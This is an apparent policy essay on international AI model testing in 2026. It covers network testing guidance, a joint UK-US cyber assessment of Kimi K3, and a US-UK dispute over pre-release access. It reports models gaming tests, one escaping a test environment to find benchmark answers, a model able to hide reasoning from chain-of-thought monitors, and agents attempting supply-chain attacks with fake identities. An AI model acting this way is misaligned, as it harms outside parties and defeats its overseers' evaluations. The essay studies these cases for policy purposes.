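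The two questions without a paper are especially important to a government that wants to adopt someone else's finding. A template would let it compare reports from different institutes, and a risk model would help it understand why a score matters. For automated AI research, a risk model would have to link a good score on engineering tasks to faster work inside a company, and that faster work to a specific harm.

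### The testing guidance of July 2026

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance document, *Best Practice*, around its July meeting in Seoul. The document is advice for third-party evaluators, such as companies that test models for businesses and governments. It is not binding, even on the network's members.

Before testing, evaluators should write down why they are running the test and define precisely what it will and won't measure. They then choose from existing benchmarks, reading the questions where they can and explaining how the benchmark relates to the ability they want to measure. They should avoid tests that are too easy or too hard to distinguish between models, and consider whether a model has seen the answers in training. If they compare a model with people, the human scores also need to be statistically sound.

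In the members' first exercise, different prompts had produced very different reading scores. Members later agreed that scoring should always be comparable, with the same criteria and graders for every model. Prompts and settings need not be identical, because a prompt that suits one model may hide what another can do. If the aim is to find each model's best performance, testers may adapt the prompts to each model, as long as they record every change, the reason for it and its effect.

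They also warn against tuning prompts on the questions used for the final score, which they call one of the most common and consequential mistakes. Testers should explore with two to five questions, use 70–80% of the rest as a tuning set, and keep 20–30% for the final test. These shares are a rule of thumb, and the network acknowledges that the absolute number of questions matters more than the percentage. The shares work badly for small benchmarks. The LAB-Bench set on molecular cloning has 33 questions, so the final test would have seven to ten. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error would be 16 to 19 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the full set. Two institutes that held out different questions could report scores 20 points apart by chance.

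The network asks testers to record, among other things, the exact version of the model and the test code, the company hosting the model, the temperature, the reasoning effort, the number of attempts and how they were combined, and whether safeguards were on. It also asks them to keep complete logs of what the model did and, if another model did the grading, to log how it graded and compare a sample of its grades with human judgments. With these records, a second institute could trace the causes of many discrepancies that readers of the 2024 reports could only guess at. However, the network does not say when one institute must show its logs to another.

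Several of the checks concern models that score well without solving the task as intended. A model may search for the answers online, delete a test that its program fails, or find a solution file that someone left in the test environment. Testers should cut off internet access where the task does not need it and use automated scanners to look for cheating. A model may also behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested. Testers should report any sign of this recognition in what the model writes, but the absence of such signs does not prove that the model was unaware.

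A faulty hosting service can also make a model look weaker than it is. The network therefore advises testers to compare early results with the developer's figures or other published scores, and to investigate large differences. This will catch faults, but it can make testers less independent, because their corrected scores will tend to move towards the developer's. As in the network's arithmetic test, the comparison would miss an error that both sides made.

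The guidance draws heavily on American work. Members name NIST's draft guide to automated testing as the most notable document they built on, and repeatedly refer readers to it for details. CAISI had a detailed text ready, which is an effective way to influence a standard. But the network also recommends British and Singaporean software and a British protocol for elicitation. Its advice to keep logs or report margins of error favours no country's companies. The EU appears mainly in a footnote about its code of practice for general-purpose models, which requires tests to be valid and reproducible. Unlike the network's recommendations, those requirements are part of a legal framework.

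### Questions the guidance does not settle

The document covers only existing automated tests written by others, mostly tests of capability. Members excluded agent tests, attempts to break safeguards, assessments that need expert judgment, uplift studies and tests of how a model tends to behave. Most of the evidence on hacking and AI development in the Claude and o1 reports came from agent tests, so it falls outside the formal scope. Members say that many of the practices also apply to agents, and they plan to work on agents next. A serious test of automated AI research would need both agents and expert judgment.

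The guidance does not cover interpretation, so it sets no thresholds for what counts as a dangerous result. Members may have had good reasons to avoid the subject, since a threshold that triggers legal duties in Europe but only discussion in the United States would be hard to negotiate. Trying to set one might also have kept them from agreeing on methods.

There is also no procedure for adopting a common verdict. The guidance does not specify who could propose one, how many members would have to support it, whether members that had not taken part in the test could join, or how a member could record its dissent. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, written by the think tank IAPS before the network changed its name, suggested giving full decision-making powers to core members and more limited roles to others. It also recommended that members agree on which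 kinds of information to exchange and set up ways to exchange it. A tiered system might have produced decisions faster, but countries in a lower tier would have had less reason to accept them.

The guidance does not cover access to unreleased models, which became a point of dispute between Washington and London in 2026. Each institute relies on its own agreements or legal powers for access, and members have not committed to sharing access to a model that only one of them can test.

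Secret results are a harder problem because, while Canada's proposal covers what testers should tell the public, the network has no corresponding rule for what governments should tell each other. In June 2026, Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented a new executive order. On 30 June, Senator Budd's office (2026) published his letter asking the White House to let CAISI publish its research. Three weeks later, the network released guidance that encourages testers to document their work openly. If CAISI makes an alarming finding about a model but may not discuss it publicly, allied governments have no agreed way to learn of it through the network, or to cite it if they hear of it privately.

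## Kimi K3, 2026: one joint finding about a Chinese model

On 23 July 2026, the day UK AISI announced the network's testing guidance, the British and American institutes published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. It is the closest thing yet to a shared determination. In the 2024 reports, the institutes attributed each result to one institute or the other, but in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), they write throughout as "UK AISI / CAISI".

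At least one of the institutes' conclusions is a capability determination in the full sense. They found Kimi K3 capable of "autonomously attacking small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" if someone directs it to and gives it initial access to the network. They also found it significantly worse at cyberattacks than the latest leading models, but better than GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, which had been the strongest open-weight model in this field. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks during the tests.

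Moonshot opened Kimi K3 to customers on 16 July and promised to release the weights by 27 July. The institutes published their text a week after the launch and four days before that deadline. The American institute had been slower to publish its results on another Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. In Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, a former State Department official recalls that the institute tested that model within a week of its release, but that the results went unpublished for months while the Commerce Department's leaders hesitated.

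### Two tests

The first test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages, and it measures how far a model can get from a known flaw towards control of the program. The most severe outcome is that the attacker can run any code on the target. The second test was "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens.

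| Measure | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Strongest US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, overall score | 32% | 24% | 76% on average |
| ExploitBench, most severe outcome (of 41) | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Simulated network, average step reached (of 32) | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| Simulated network, complete attacks in ten attempts | 1 | Not stated | 6 and 7 |

The 76% average comes from Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*. The zero for GLM-5.2 comes from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

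The 44-point gap between Kimi K3 and the American models on ExploitBench is too large to be luck. If every task were a simple pass or fail, the standard error of a 32% score on 41 tasks would be about 7 percentage points, and partial credit can only make it smaller. If the scores are treated as independent, the standard error of the gap is about 10 points, so the gap is more than four standard errors. By the same rough method, Kimi K3's 8-point lead over GLM-5.2 is less than one standard error. A paired comparison would be more precise because both models faced the same tasks, but the institutes published only totals. Kimi K3 also got six steps further on average in the network attack, which makes its lead over GLM-5.2 more believable.

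Zero successes in 41 tasks does not rule out that the model can sometimes achieve the most severe outcome, because a model that achieved it on 7% of such tasks would still have no successes in 41 about one time in 20.

One complete attack in ten attempts is also an imprecise measurement, consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. UK AISI had reported three complete attacks in ten for Claude Mythos Preview in April, and the South Korean news site Digital Today reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed two in ten. On this measure alone, nobody could distinguish Kimi K3 from an American model that had been among the best in the world three months earlier. The most capable models had since reached six or seven complete attacks in ten.

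The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately left a route to the end. The institutes therefore limited their conclusion to small and badly protected systems.

### A scale in odds

The institutes also placed Kimi K3 on a chart of American and Chinese models over time. CAISI had developed the method in its earlier reports, borrowing from item response theory, a technique that exam designers use. The method estimates the difficulty of every task and the ability of every model together, so a model gets more credit for solving tasks that most others fail. This puts models on the same scale even if they did not all take the same tests.

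The scale works in odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A gap of 400 points means that the stronger model's odds on any given task are ten times higher:

ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points ÷ 400)

Suppose the stronger model solves a task 80% of the time. Its odds are 80 ÷ 20 = 4. A model 400 points lower has a tenth of those odds, 0.4, so it succeeds 0.4 ÷ 1.4, or about 29%, of the time. On an easy task that the stronger model solves 99% of the time, the same gap would reduce the rate only to about 91%. A gap in points therefore does not correspond to a fixed gap in percentages. When CAISI (2026) assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro in May, it described the scale as threefold odds for every 200 points. This is consistent with tenfold odds for every 400 points, since the square root of 10 is about 3.2.

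CAISI's estimates for the other models are based on many tasks from several areas of hacking. For Kimi K3 the institutes had only the 41 tasks of ExploitBench, so its estimate has a wider confidence interval than the others. Tasks that are much too hard for a model add little precision, because a slightly stronger or much weaker model would fail them too.

The interval accounts for chance, but it may not account for everything a single benchmark leaves out. All 41 tasks test one skill on one piece of software, so a model could be average at that skill and good at something else.

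Moonshot later published a result that shows how much the choice of tasks matters. In October it reported that Kimi K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks in its in-house hacking test, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. This figure is close to the institutes' 32% but measures something different. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains that Moonshot's test gives credit only for the most severe outcome, which Kimi K3 never reached on ExploitBench. Moonshot used recently disclosed flaws in other software, such as the Linux kernel, gave the model a short hint and counted success within three attempts. Any of these differences could explain why the same model succeeded on a third of one set of tasks and none of the other. A government would have been wrong to conclude from the score of 0 of 41 that Kimi K3 could not achieve this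 outcome.

### What the institutes could not test

UK AISI and CAISI ran only a selection of their cyber tests because of "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". The weights were not yet public, so the institutes presumably had to use a copy on someone else's servers. An institute might well hesitate to send its private tasks to a machine that a Chinese company could monitor, but neither institute gave this reason or explained further.

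Some security practitioners objected online that the token limit had held Kimi K3 back, and that it was closer to the leading models than the scores suggested. Their objection to the limit was reasonable, because a model that reasons at length before every step uses up its tokens sooner. Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), says the model would at first run at maximum thinking effort by default, with more economical modes to follow.

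UK AISI had made a similar admission about its own work earlier in July. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), which covers GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, says that the set-up probably underestimated such models slightly because it was not tuned to each one. The paper adds that when a model stalls on the simulated network, the step count does not show whether it lacked hacking skill or could not keep a long plan going. Both cautions probably apply to Kimi K3, which faced the same network under the same limit. But a slight underestimate would not close a 44-point gap on ExploitBench.

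The scores could also be too high. On 21 July UK AISI reported finding that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability tests. According to Constantin, Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August and went online to find a benchmark's answers. The institutes do not say whether they checked Kimi K3's July attempts for similar cheating.

The comparison with American models is the hardest part for an outsider to verify. The institutes did not name "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" in their text and gave averages for the group. UK AISI had named Mythos Preview when it reported on that model alone. The institutes also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, which is sensible if the aim is to compare each model's full capability, but ordinary customers cannot do this and so cannot repeat the test.

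The choice also limits what a government can conclude about security from the finding. A criminal who wants to use a public American model has to get past its safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the testers, and anyone who holds the weights can try to remove them. Kimi K3 may therefore be more useful to a criminal even if it is less capable at hacking. To learn which model adds more risk, a government would need scores for the American models with their safeguards on, which the institutes did not publish.

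A retest could have settled several of these questions. UK AISI had announced that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open-weight models once the weights were out, and The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) confirms that Moonshot released them. The institutes updated their assessment on 12 August, but they still called it preliminary and based the overall estimate on ExploitBench alone. As of 25 November, UK AISI's list of publications included no later test of the model, and the institutes do not appear to have answered their critics publicly.

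On 23 October, three months after the joint assessment, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so from then on the joint finding described an older model. The new model solved 81% of the tasks in the in-house test, up from a third for Kimi K3. Moonshot had removed hacking-related material from the new model's training, and without that step it would have scored 90.5%.

### What each institute had found alone

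Each institute had already tested GLM-5.2 separately, so their joint and independent work can be compared. CAISI (2026) found the model's cyber capabilities similar to those of Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. UK AISI found the same on its own set of 70 short tasks, but on its simulated networks GLM-5.2 was on par with the older Opus 4.5, from November 2025.

UK AISI uses such matches to estimate how far open-weight models lag behind. It finds a closed model (one whose weights the developer keeps private) with about the same score and counts the months between the two releases. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven on the networks. The lag had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. Defenders have this long to prepare before anyone can download capabilities that only the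 leading companies can offer today. UK AISI did not assume that the next open-weight models would keep up, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made unusually large jumps in April. The joint assessment gives no lag in months for Kimi K3.

For a sceptic, the agreement on GLM-5.2 is in one way better evidence than the joint text on Kimi K3. Two teams tested GLM-5.2, wrote separate reports and came to nearly the same conclusion. The institutes committed two governments to the Kimi K3 finding by publishing it jointly, but outsiders cannot tell which institute ran which test, or whether either repeated the other's work. The simulated network was UK AISI's and the odds scale was CAISI's, so each number may have come from a single team.

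CAISI's earlier reports on Chinese models had covered a much wider range of subjects. In late 2025 it tested Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, on programming, science and mathematics as well as hacking, where the model scored 40% on Cybench against 73.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI also counted downloads and measured censorship. The model agreed with about 26% of a set of Chinese Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese, and 7% when asked in English. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* (2026) reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models overall. UK AISI put the same model five months behind on short hacking tasks. The two estimates can both be correct, because CAISI's covers five fields and UK AISI's only one.

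Some of the earlier reports also came with political commentary. When CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement that "American AI dominates". The joint assessment has no such commentary and no finding on censorship. CAISI's own summary on GLM-5.2, published six days earlier, also leaves out both, so the British co-author, UK AISI, may not be the reason for the omissions, even though it does not work on freedom of speech.

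### Who used the finding

News reports emphasised different parts of the joint text. Shen, writing for Hong Kong's *South China Morning Post*, presented the low scores as a challenge to Washington's growing anxiety about Chinese open-source AI. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* led with the one successful attempt and noted that third parties could now run the model on their own machines.

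Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with the Chinese Communist Party, quoted the finding on safeguards in a letter to Lutnick on 13 August (Khanna, 2026). Khanna also cited the escape from the test environment and asked how the Commerce Department would prevent similar incidents with future Chinese models. Khanna complained that CAISI had no permanent director. Its last one had resigned in July after three months, and the one before had lasted four days. Khanna used the joint finding, without questioning it, to argue that CAISI needed stability.

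The Decoder connected the result to a separate accusation by Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser. He had accused Moonshot of distillation, or training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's Fable model. Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking help, so those outputs would contain little of it. That could explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks and badly on ExploitBench. The explanation is plausible, but the institutes did not test it, and a model can score poorly at hacking for many other reasons. Moonshot attributes the later rise in hacking ability to security material in its general training data and security tasks in further training. If distillation did leave a gap in Kimi K3's skills, Moonshot had largely filled it by October.

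China's Commerce Ministry rejected the accusation of distillation and argued that the practice is common in both countries, according to CSET's translation of its statement, *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* (2026). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the statement as Beijing's first direct response to the American claims about Moonshot. There is no sign that the ministry disputed the cyber finding. Moonshot does not appear to have replied to the assessment either, and no third government seems to have adopted it publicly.

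### Credibility outside the alliance

The former official writing in Just Security argues that regular joint assessments by close partners would make it much harder for Beijing to dismiss restrictions on Chinese models as American protectionism. The Kimi K3 case neither confirms nor refutes this. Beijing did not dismiss the finding, but it had little reason to, because a report that a Chinese model is less dangerous than its American rivals weakens the case for banning it. Moonshot had also conceded at launch that Kimi K3's overall performance trailed the best American models. A finding that Beijing or a Chinese company had an interest in disputing would be a better test of the institutes' credibility.

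Some readers outside the alliance accepted the numbers without question. Antipov (2026), in the Russian article *17 из 32. «Убийца Fable 5» эпично провалил экзамен на виртуального взломщика*, used the average of 17 steps out of 32 as proof that the "Fable 5 killer" had spectacularly failed its hacking exam. This shows that a British and American result can spread even to a country hostile to both governments. But a security news site risks nothing by repeating an amusing score, whereas a ministry has to defend its decision to ban a product.

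It is also unclear how much the second signature mattered to readers. The Decoder's article on the release of the weights attributed the finding to a British institute alone and called the test independent. Perhaps the British name carried more weight than the American one, or the writer simply shortened a long attribution. Either way, at least one reader accepted the result without relying on two governments having signed it.

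A second government adds most to a finding when its interests differ from the first's. Britain has no leading developer that competes with Moonshot, so it has less commercial reason than the United States to belittle a Chinese model. Just Security notes that Kimi K3 was the first Chinese model to receive a standalone assessment from UK AISI, whose published work had until 2026 concerned American systems. That record makes it harder to accuse the institute of singling out China. But Britain is a close American ally and its institute depends on American companies for early access to their models, so an official in Brazil or Indonesia could reasonably count the two signatures as less than two independent opinions. The article proposes bringing in evaluators from India, Israel, the Netherlands, Poland and Taiwan. India's participation might persuade such an official, but Taiwan's would give Beijing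 an easy reason to reject the result.

Any government with a few engineers and enough computing power can check part of the finding itself, because ExploitBench and Kimi K3's weights are public. It could give the model more attempts or a larger token allowance and see whether the result is still zero. It could not rerun the comparison with American models whose safeguards the institutes had switched off, so it would still have to trust the institutes on the size of the American lead.

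## The 2026 dispute over British access to American models

Kimi K3 was already on sale when the British and American institutes tested it, so they did not need Moonshot's permission. A foreign institute needs the developer's consent to test an American model before its release, and in 2026 it began to need the US government's as well. According to officials in both countries, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic that September to keep new models from UK AISI until American testers had seen them. A British newspaper reported in October that the White House had dropped the request.

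### An unpublished framework

The American government had already intervened in model releases that summer. In June it temporarily restricted exports of two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, shutting out foreign users (Kelly, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, 2026). The Commerce Department was concerned that users could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic revoked access to both for a time. Later that month the administration asked OpenAI to limit its next release. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that this was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo quoted in Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

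An executive order of 2 June had set a deadline for a framework to test whether the most advanced American models could carry out cyberattacks. In early August a White House official said the framework was ready, Stanciuc reported. The White House did not publish it. TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026) reported that it was unclear whether or when the details would appear and how officials would enforce the process. Outsiders know about its scope only from accounts of a private meeting between officials and AI companies. Three people familiar with the discussions said the review would cover only closed models, according to giga.law's *White House to Exclude Review of Some AI Models for Security Risks*.

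Because the framework is secret, allied governments do not know how long a review takes or what result would hold up a release, but they know that the tests concern hacking. A model that could greatly speed up AI research but was no better at hacking than its predecessors might pass easily.

The government also influenced which organisations received a model early. Anthropic's Glasswing programme and OpenAI's Daybreak programme give selected partners access to the companies' strongest models. CNBC, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported in August that the companies now needed government approval for their lists of partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

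### The request to withhold models

Anthropic launched Claude Mythos 5.1, a model for cybersecurity and the life sciences, on 1 September. It offered the model only to approved partners and did not give it to UK AISI. According to *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026), this was the first time the company had bypassed the institute before a release. Anthropic said in its announcement that only a set of American organisations had access, and that it was working with the American government to include more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office replied that UK AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic, but did not say whether the institute had asked for the model.

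Politico reported an explanation three weeks later, on 24 September. It said that the Office of the National Cyber Director, part of the White House, had asked both companies to hold back new models until the United States had reviewed them. A senior official told Politico that the office had done so "because they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model. The official also said that the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, adds that a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day.

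Anthropic publicly restricted Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, and UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute did not have it, but the evidence for the request comes from unnamed people. Politico cited one person familiar with the matter and one senior American official, according to a Reuters summary in Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Bloomberg cited a British official, which makes the story more credible than most leaks because the two governments had different interests. Neither outlet got a reply from the White House. Anthropic would not discuss the matter with Politico, and OpenAI gave Bloomberg no comment. Nobody has published the request, so its date and exact terms are unknown.

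The date of the American order matters because the accounts are hard to reconcile. According to *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026), the order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, Anthropic must have received it by 1 September. Yet OpenAI gave UK AISI its new model, GPT-6 Astra, before releasing it on 3 September. OpenAI may have received the order later, American reviewers may already have finished with Astra, or OpenAI may have decided not to comply. If the official was right that the policy covered every new model, an early American review of Astra is the simplest explanation, but no public evidence confirms it.

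It is also uncertain which other models the request affected. On 22 September Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, took Politico's report to mean that the White House had asked the companies to withhold these three. Neither company had confirmed this by the time of publication. If the companies did withhold them, Britain lost less than it had with Mythos 5.1, which UK AISI could not buy. UK AISI could try the three models as an ordinary customer once they were public, though it would still need the companies' help to switch off the safeguards.

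The official's two reasons also support delays of different lengths. A model that finds unknown flaws in common software gives its first users knowledge they could use for attack or repair. OpenAI reported that Astra had found such flaws in a widely used browser and an operating system, and had written working attacks on both. The American government has good reason to want such flaws repaired before more people can find them. But this argument supports a delay only until the repairs are done, and British ministries probably run much of the same software, so they need the warning too. The argument from nationality sets no limit on the delay, because it would let American officials go first for as long as the companies are American.

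### The reported reversal

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models. It credited behind-the-scenes lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister. Reuters, whose story ran in The Straits Times as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), cited only the Telegraph and got no immediate comment from representatives of Trump, OpenAI or Anthropic.

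According to Butcher's summary, the Telegraph named Google DeepMind as well as Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose models Britain could test again. The September reports had mentioned only Anthropic and OpenAI. The request may have been broader than Politico knew, or the Telegraph may have listed the companies that usually work with UK AISI. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London but belongs to an American company. If the request did cover Google DeepMind, then the country that hosts a laboratory has less control over it than the country its owner comes from.

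Cavanaugh and Camilleri, writing in mid-November, treated the reversal as settled and put the interruption at 17 days, the time between the two newspaper reports. But UK AISI had been without Mythos 5.1 since at least 1 September, 40 days before the Telegraph's story. Neither government appears to have published the new terms, so outsiders cannot tell whether British testers may now start at the same time as the Americans or must still wait for them to finish.

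Also, little is publicly known about what UK AISI did with its restored access. Its list of publications up to 26 October includes no evaluation of Mythos 5.1 or the three models released on 22 September. The institute may have tested them privately, and developers sometimes publish its results in their own reports.

The British government did not seek a legal right to test models in response to the dispute. According to Butcher, Narayan was due to argue on 12 October that the leading companies could not be left to regulate themselves. He also planned to announce changes to a cybersecurity bill that would tighten the rules on how operators of critical infrastructure report AI-related breaches. The government would learn about attacks from these reports, but UK AISI would not gain a right to see a model. Cavanaugh and Camilleri advise the institute to put more effort into work that does not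 depend on early access, such as research and support for British testing companies.

### What UK AISI tested in those weeks

UK AISI's tests of Astra show that a second government can contribute a lot before a release, but may have little time to do it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on the day of release, includes the British results, which concern how easily people could monitor the model. Companies look for signs of misbehaviour in a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers or acts. This method fails if the model can do its reasoning without writing it down, or can choose to leave out anything incriminating.

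UK AISI tested Astra on competition mathematics problems without letting it write any reasoning. The institute estimated that Astra solves half of the problems that would take a person 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It also asked the models to follow a restriction on what they wrote in their reasoning. Astra obeyed in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%, though Astra's control weakened over longer stretches. UK AISI also found that Astra wrote in a compressed style with more unclear phrases.

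UK AISI concluded that Astra had capabilities that could help it evade monitoring. It did not test whether the model actually evades monitors, and it ran out of time before completing any tests of Astra's monitorability as an agent, which were the tests closest to real use. The institute said its analysis was shallow because testing time was limited, and warned that the mathematics result might be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI does not say why the time was short.

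UK AISI continued testing Astra after its release. On 28 September, four days after Politico's report, the institute published a finding that Astra attempted unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder plants malicious code in software that other people rely on. A request to withhold new models did not prevent this testing, because Astra was already on the market. The finding came 25 days too late to influence the decision to release the model.

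Other governments had only OpenAI's judgment on whether Astra could automate AI research. OpenAI used five tests of what it calls AI self-improvement and decided that Astra did not reach its High threshold. In one test, the model solved 78% of 41 tasks based on real bugs from OpenAI's research that had taken experienced staff hours or days to fix. The other tests included writing fast code for OpenAI's hardware and training small language models. The system card gives no government institute's result on this question. An outside institute could not have built the debugging test itself, because the bugs came from the company's private experiments.

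### Why a tester's own security matters

UK AISI had a serious security incident of its own that summer. In 10 of 122 runs of a cyber test in late July, agents with open internet access took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to try to get malicious code into a public software project, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. The institute stopped the related tests within an hour of the alert and published an update on its security changes on 1 October. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that open internet access is no longer standard in AISI's cyber tests.

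A developer that gives a tester a model with its safeguards switched off depends on the tester to contain it. If the tester fails, the developer may have to explain an attack that it didn't order and couldn't have stopped. The developer also depends on how the tester handles other companies' models. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, in the same British test, had reused an access token that another laboratory's agent had left publicly accessible. An unreleased model is also worth stealing, and each additional organisation with access is another place it could be stolen from.

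None of the accounts of the White House request connects it with this incident, and the American official gave other reasons. Poor security would also be a weak argument for treating Britain differently, because OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents in their own tests. Butcher notes that Geoffrey Irving, UK AISI's former chief scientist, told the Guardian that AI companies could not prevent a hostile country from stealing their models. Developers and governments can reasonably demand strict security from every tester, including American ones. Strict security is more important in a joint test than in a national one, because the developer may stop trusting both institutes if either makes a mistake.

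### How a host government can stop a joint test

Pre-deployment testing now depends on the developer's home government as well as on the developer. That government can put pressure on a company by restricting exports, as the Commerce Department did in June, and reportedly by influencing lists of early partners. In September, Washington only made a request, but Anthropic had recently seen how quickly a directive could cut off its foreign customers.

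The United States did not have to leave any agreement to delay British access. UK AISI describes the memorandum of April 2024 as a deal to share model access, among other things, but the only joint test planned in it was on a public model. The network's members have not promised each other access either, and developers cooperate with Britain voluntarily. Washington had renegotiated its agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI earlier in the year, so it could keep testing while Britain waited.

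A government that withdraws from a treaty normally has to give notice, and other countries can ask why, but a quiet request to a company leaves no such record. The public learned about this request because journalists noticed that a test was missing and officials talked. A less prominent model might have gone untested in Britain without anyone outside the two governments and the company knowing.

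The resulting division of labour was close to the Bletchley plan of 2023, except that the plan included sharing the results. None of the reports on the September request mentions an American offer to share the review's results with Britain. Without such an offer, Britain would lose its own test and get nothing in return.

A host government can do much of this damage just by delaying access. Suppose a developer sets aside three weeks for outside testing and the American review takes two. UK AISI then has one week, which is enough for some automated tests but too little for expert red teaming or uplift studies. The institutes also can't compare notes during the work, as they could in 2024. If British testers start only after the Americans have finished, they can check a conclusion but have little influence over how the Americans reached it.

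The host can also affect which models a second institute tests. In July, CAISI and UK AISI published their joint finding on a Chinese model, and by September the US government was asking American companies to withhold their new models from UK AISI. The two decisions may have been unrelated, but a sceptical third government could fairly conclude that the United States welcomes joint testing when the model belongs to a rival. If the institutes jointly test American models only when the US government is comfortable with it, the published findings will give a distorted picture of what those models can do, even if every result is accurate.

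The American power to exclude Britain has limits. American developers may want British testing because it finds faults before customers do, and foreign customers may value an assessment by another government. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit UK AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities through its pre-deployment work. The reported reversal, after less than three weeks of publicity, suggests that excluding Britain had greater drawbacks than the White House had expected or that Britain had something useful to offer, but it is impossible to say which without a public explanation.

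Evidence about automated AI research would be especially vulnerable to this kind of pressure because it would have to include a company's project records and computing logs. If the White House hesitates to let an ally test a finished model, it is likely to be more cautious about revealing the methods used to build it.

### What other governments agreed

Other governments were also working on arrangements for testing in 2026, but few of their texts address access to unreleased models.

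| Text | Access to models | Shared results | Other cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK–Australia agreement between institutes, May | Not mentioned in UK AISI's summary | Research findings | Good practice in evaluation |
| UK–Germany statement, June | Not mentioned in UK AISI's summary | Not mentioned in UK AISI's summary | Safe development and understanding of risks |
| Call by 21 countries and the European Commission, September | Asks companies to give qualified outside experts enough access | Reports of serious incidents | Common standards and a possible international body |
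| UK–Canada partnership, October | No promise | Information on risks and capabilities | Possible staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations |

The German statement of 30 June promises only cooperation, according to UK AISI's summary. The Australian agreement, signed a month earlier, goes slightly further because the institutes will share research findings, though these need not include confidential results on a named model. Neither Germany nor Australia is home to OpenAI or Anthropic, so neither could have promised Britain access to those companies' models.

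Britain and Canada renewed their partnership on 13 October, two days after the reported American reversal. The governments will hold regular exchanges on the capabilities of advanced models. They will also share sensitive reporting through the channels of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, according to the Cabinet Office. These channels could carry the secret findings that the network has no agreed way to pass on. But they leave out most of the network's members, and a finding that reaches a ministry through intelligence channels is hard to use in public. The two governments promise only to explore coordinated evaluations.

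In September, a wider group of leaders and ministers from 21 countries joined the European Commission in issuing the most ambitious text. They call for mandatory tests before release, with assessment by outside experts who have enough access to judge the risks. They also want countries in every region to be able to obtain trusted evaluations. They ask UN members to consider a new body that would set standards, check compliance and bring governments together when a model crosses an agreed threshold. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists Germany, Canada, Spain, Australia and Singapore among the signatories.

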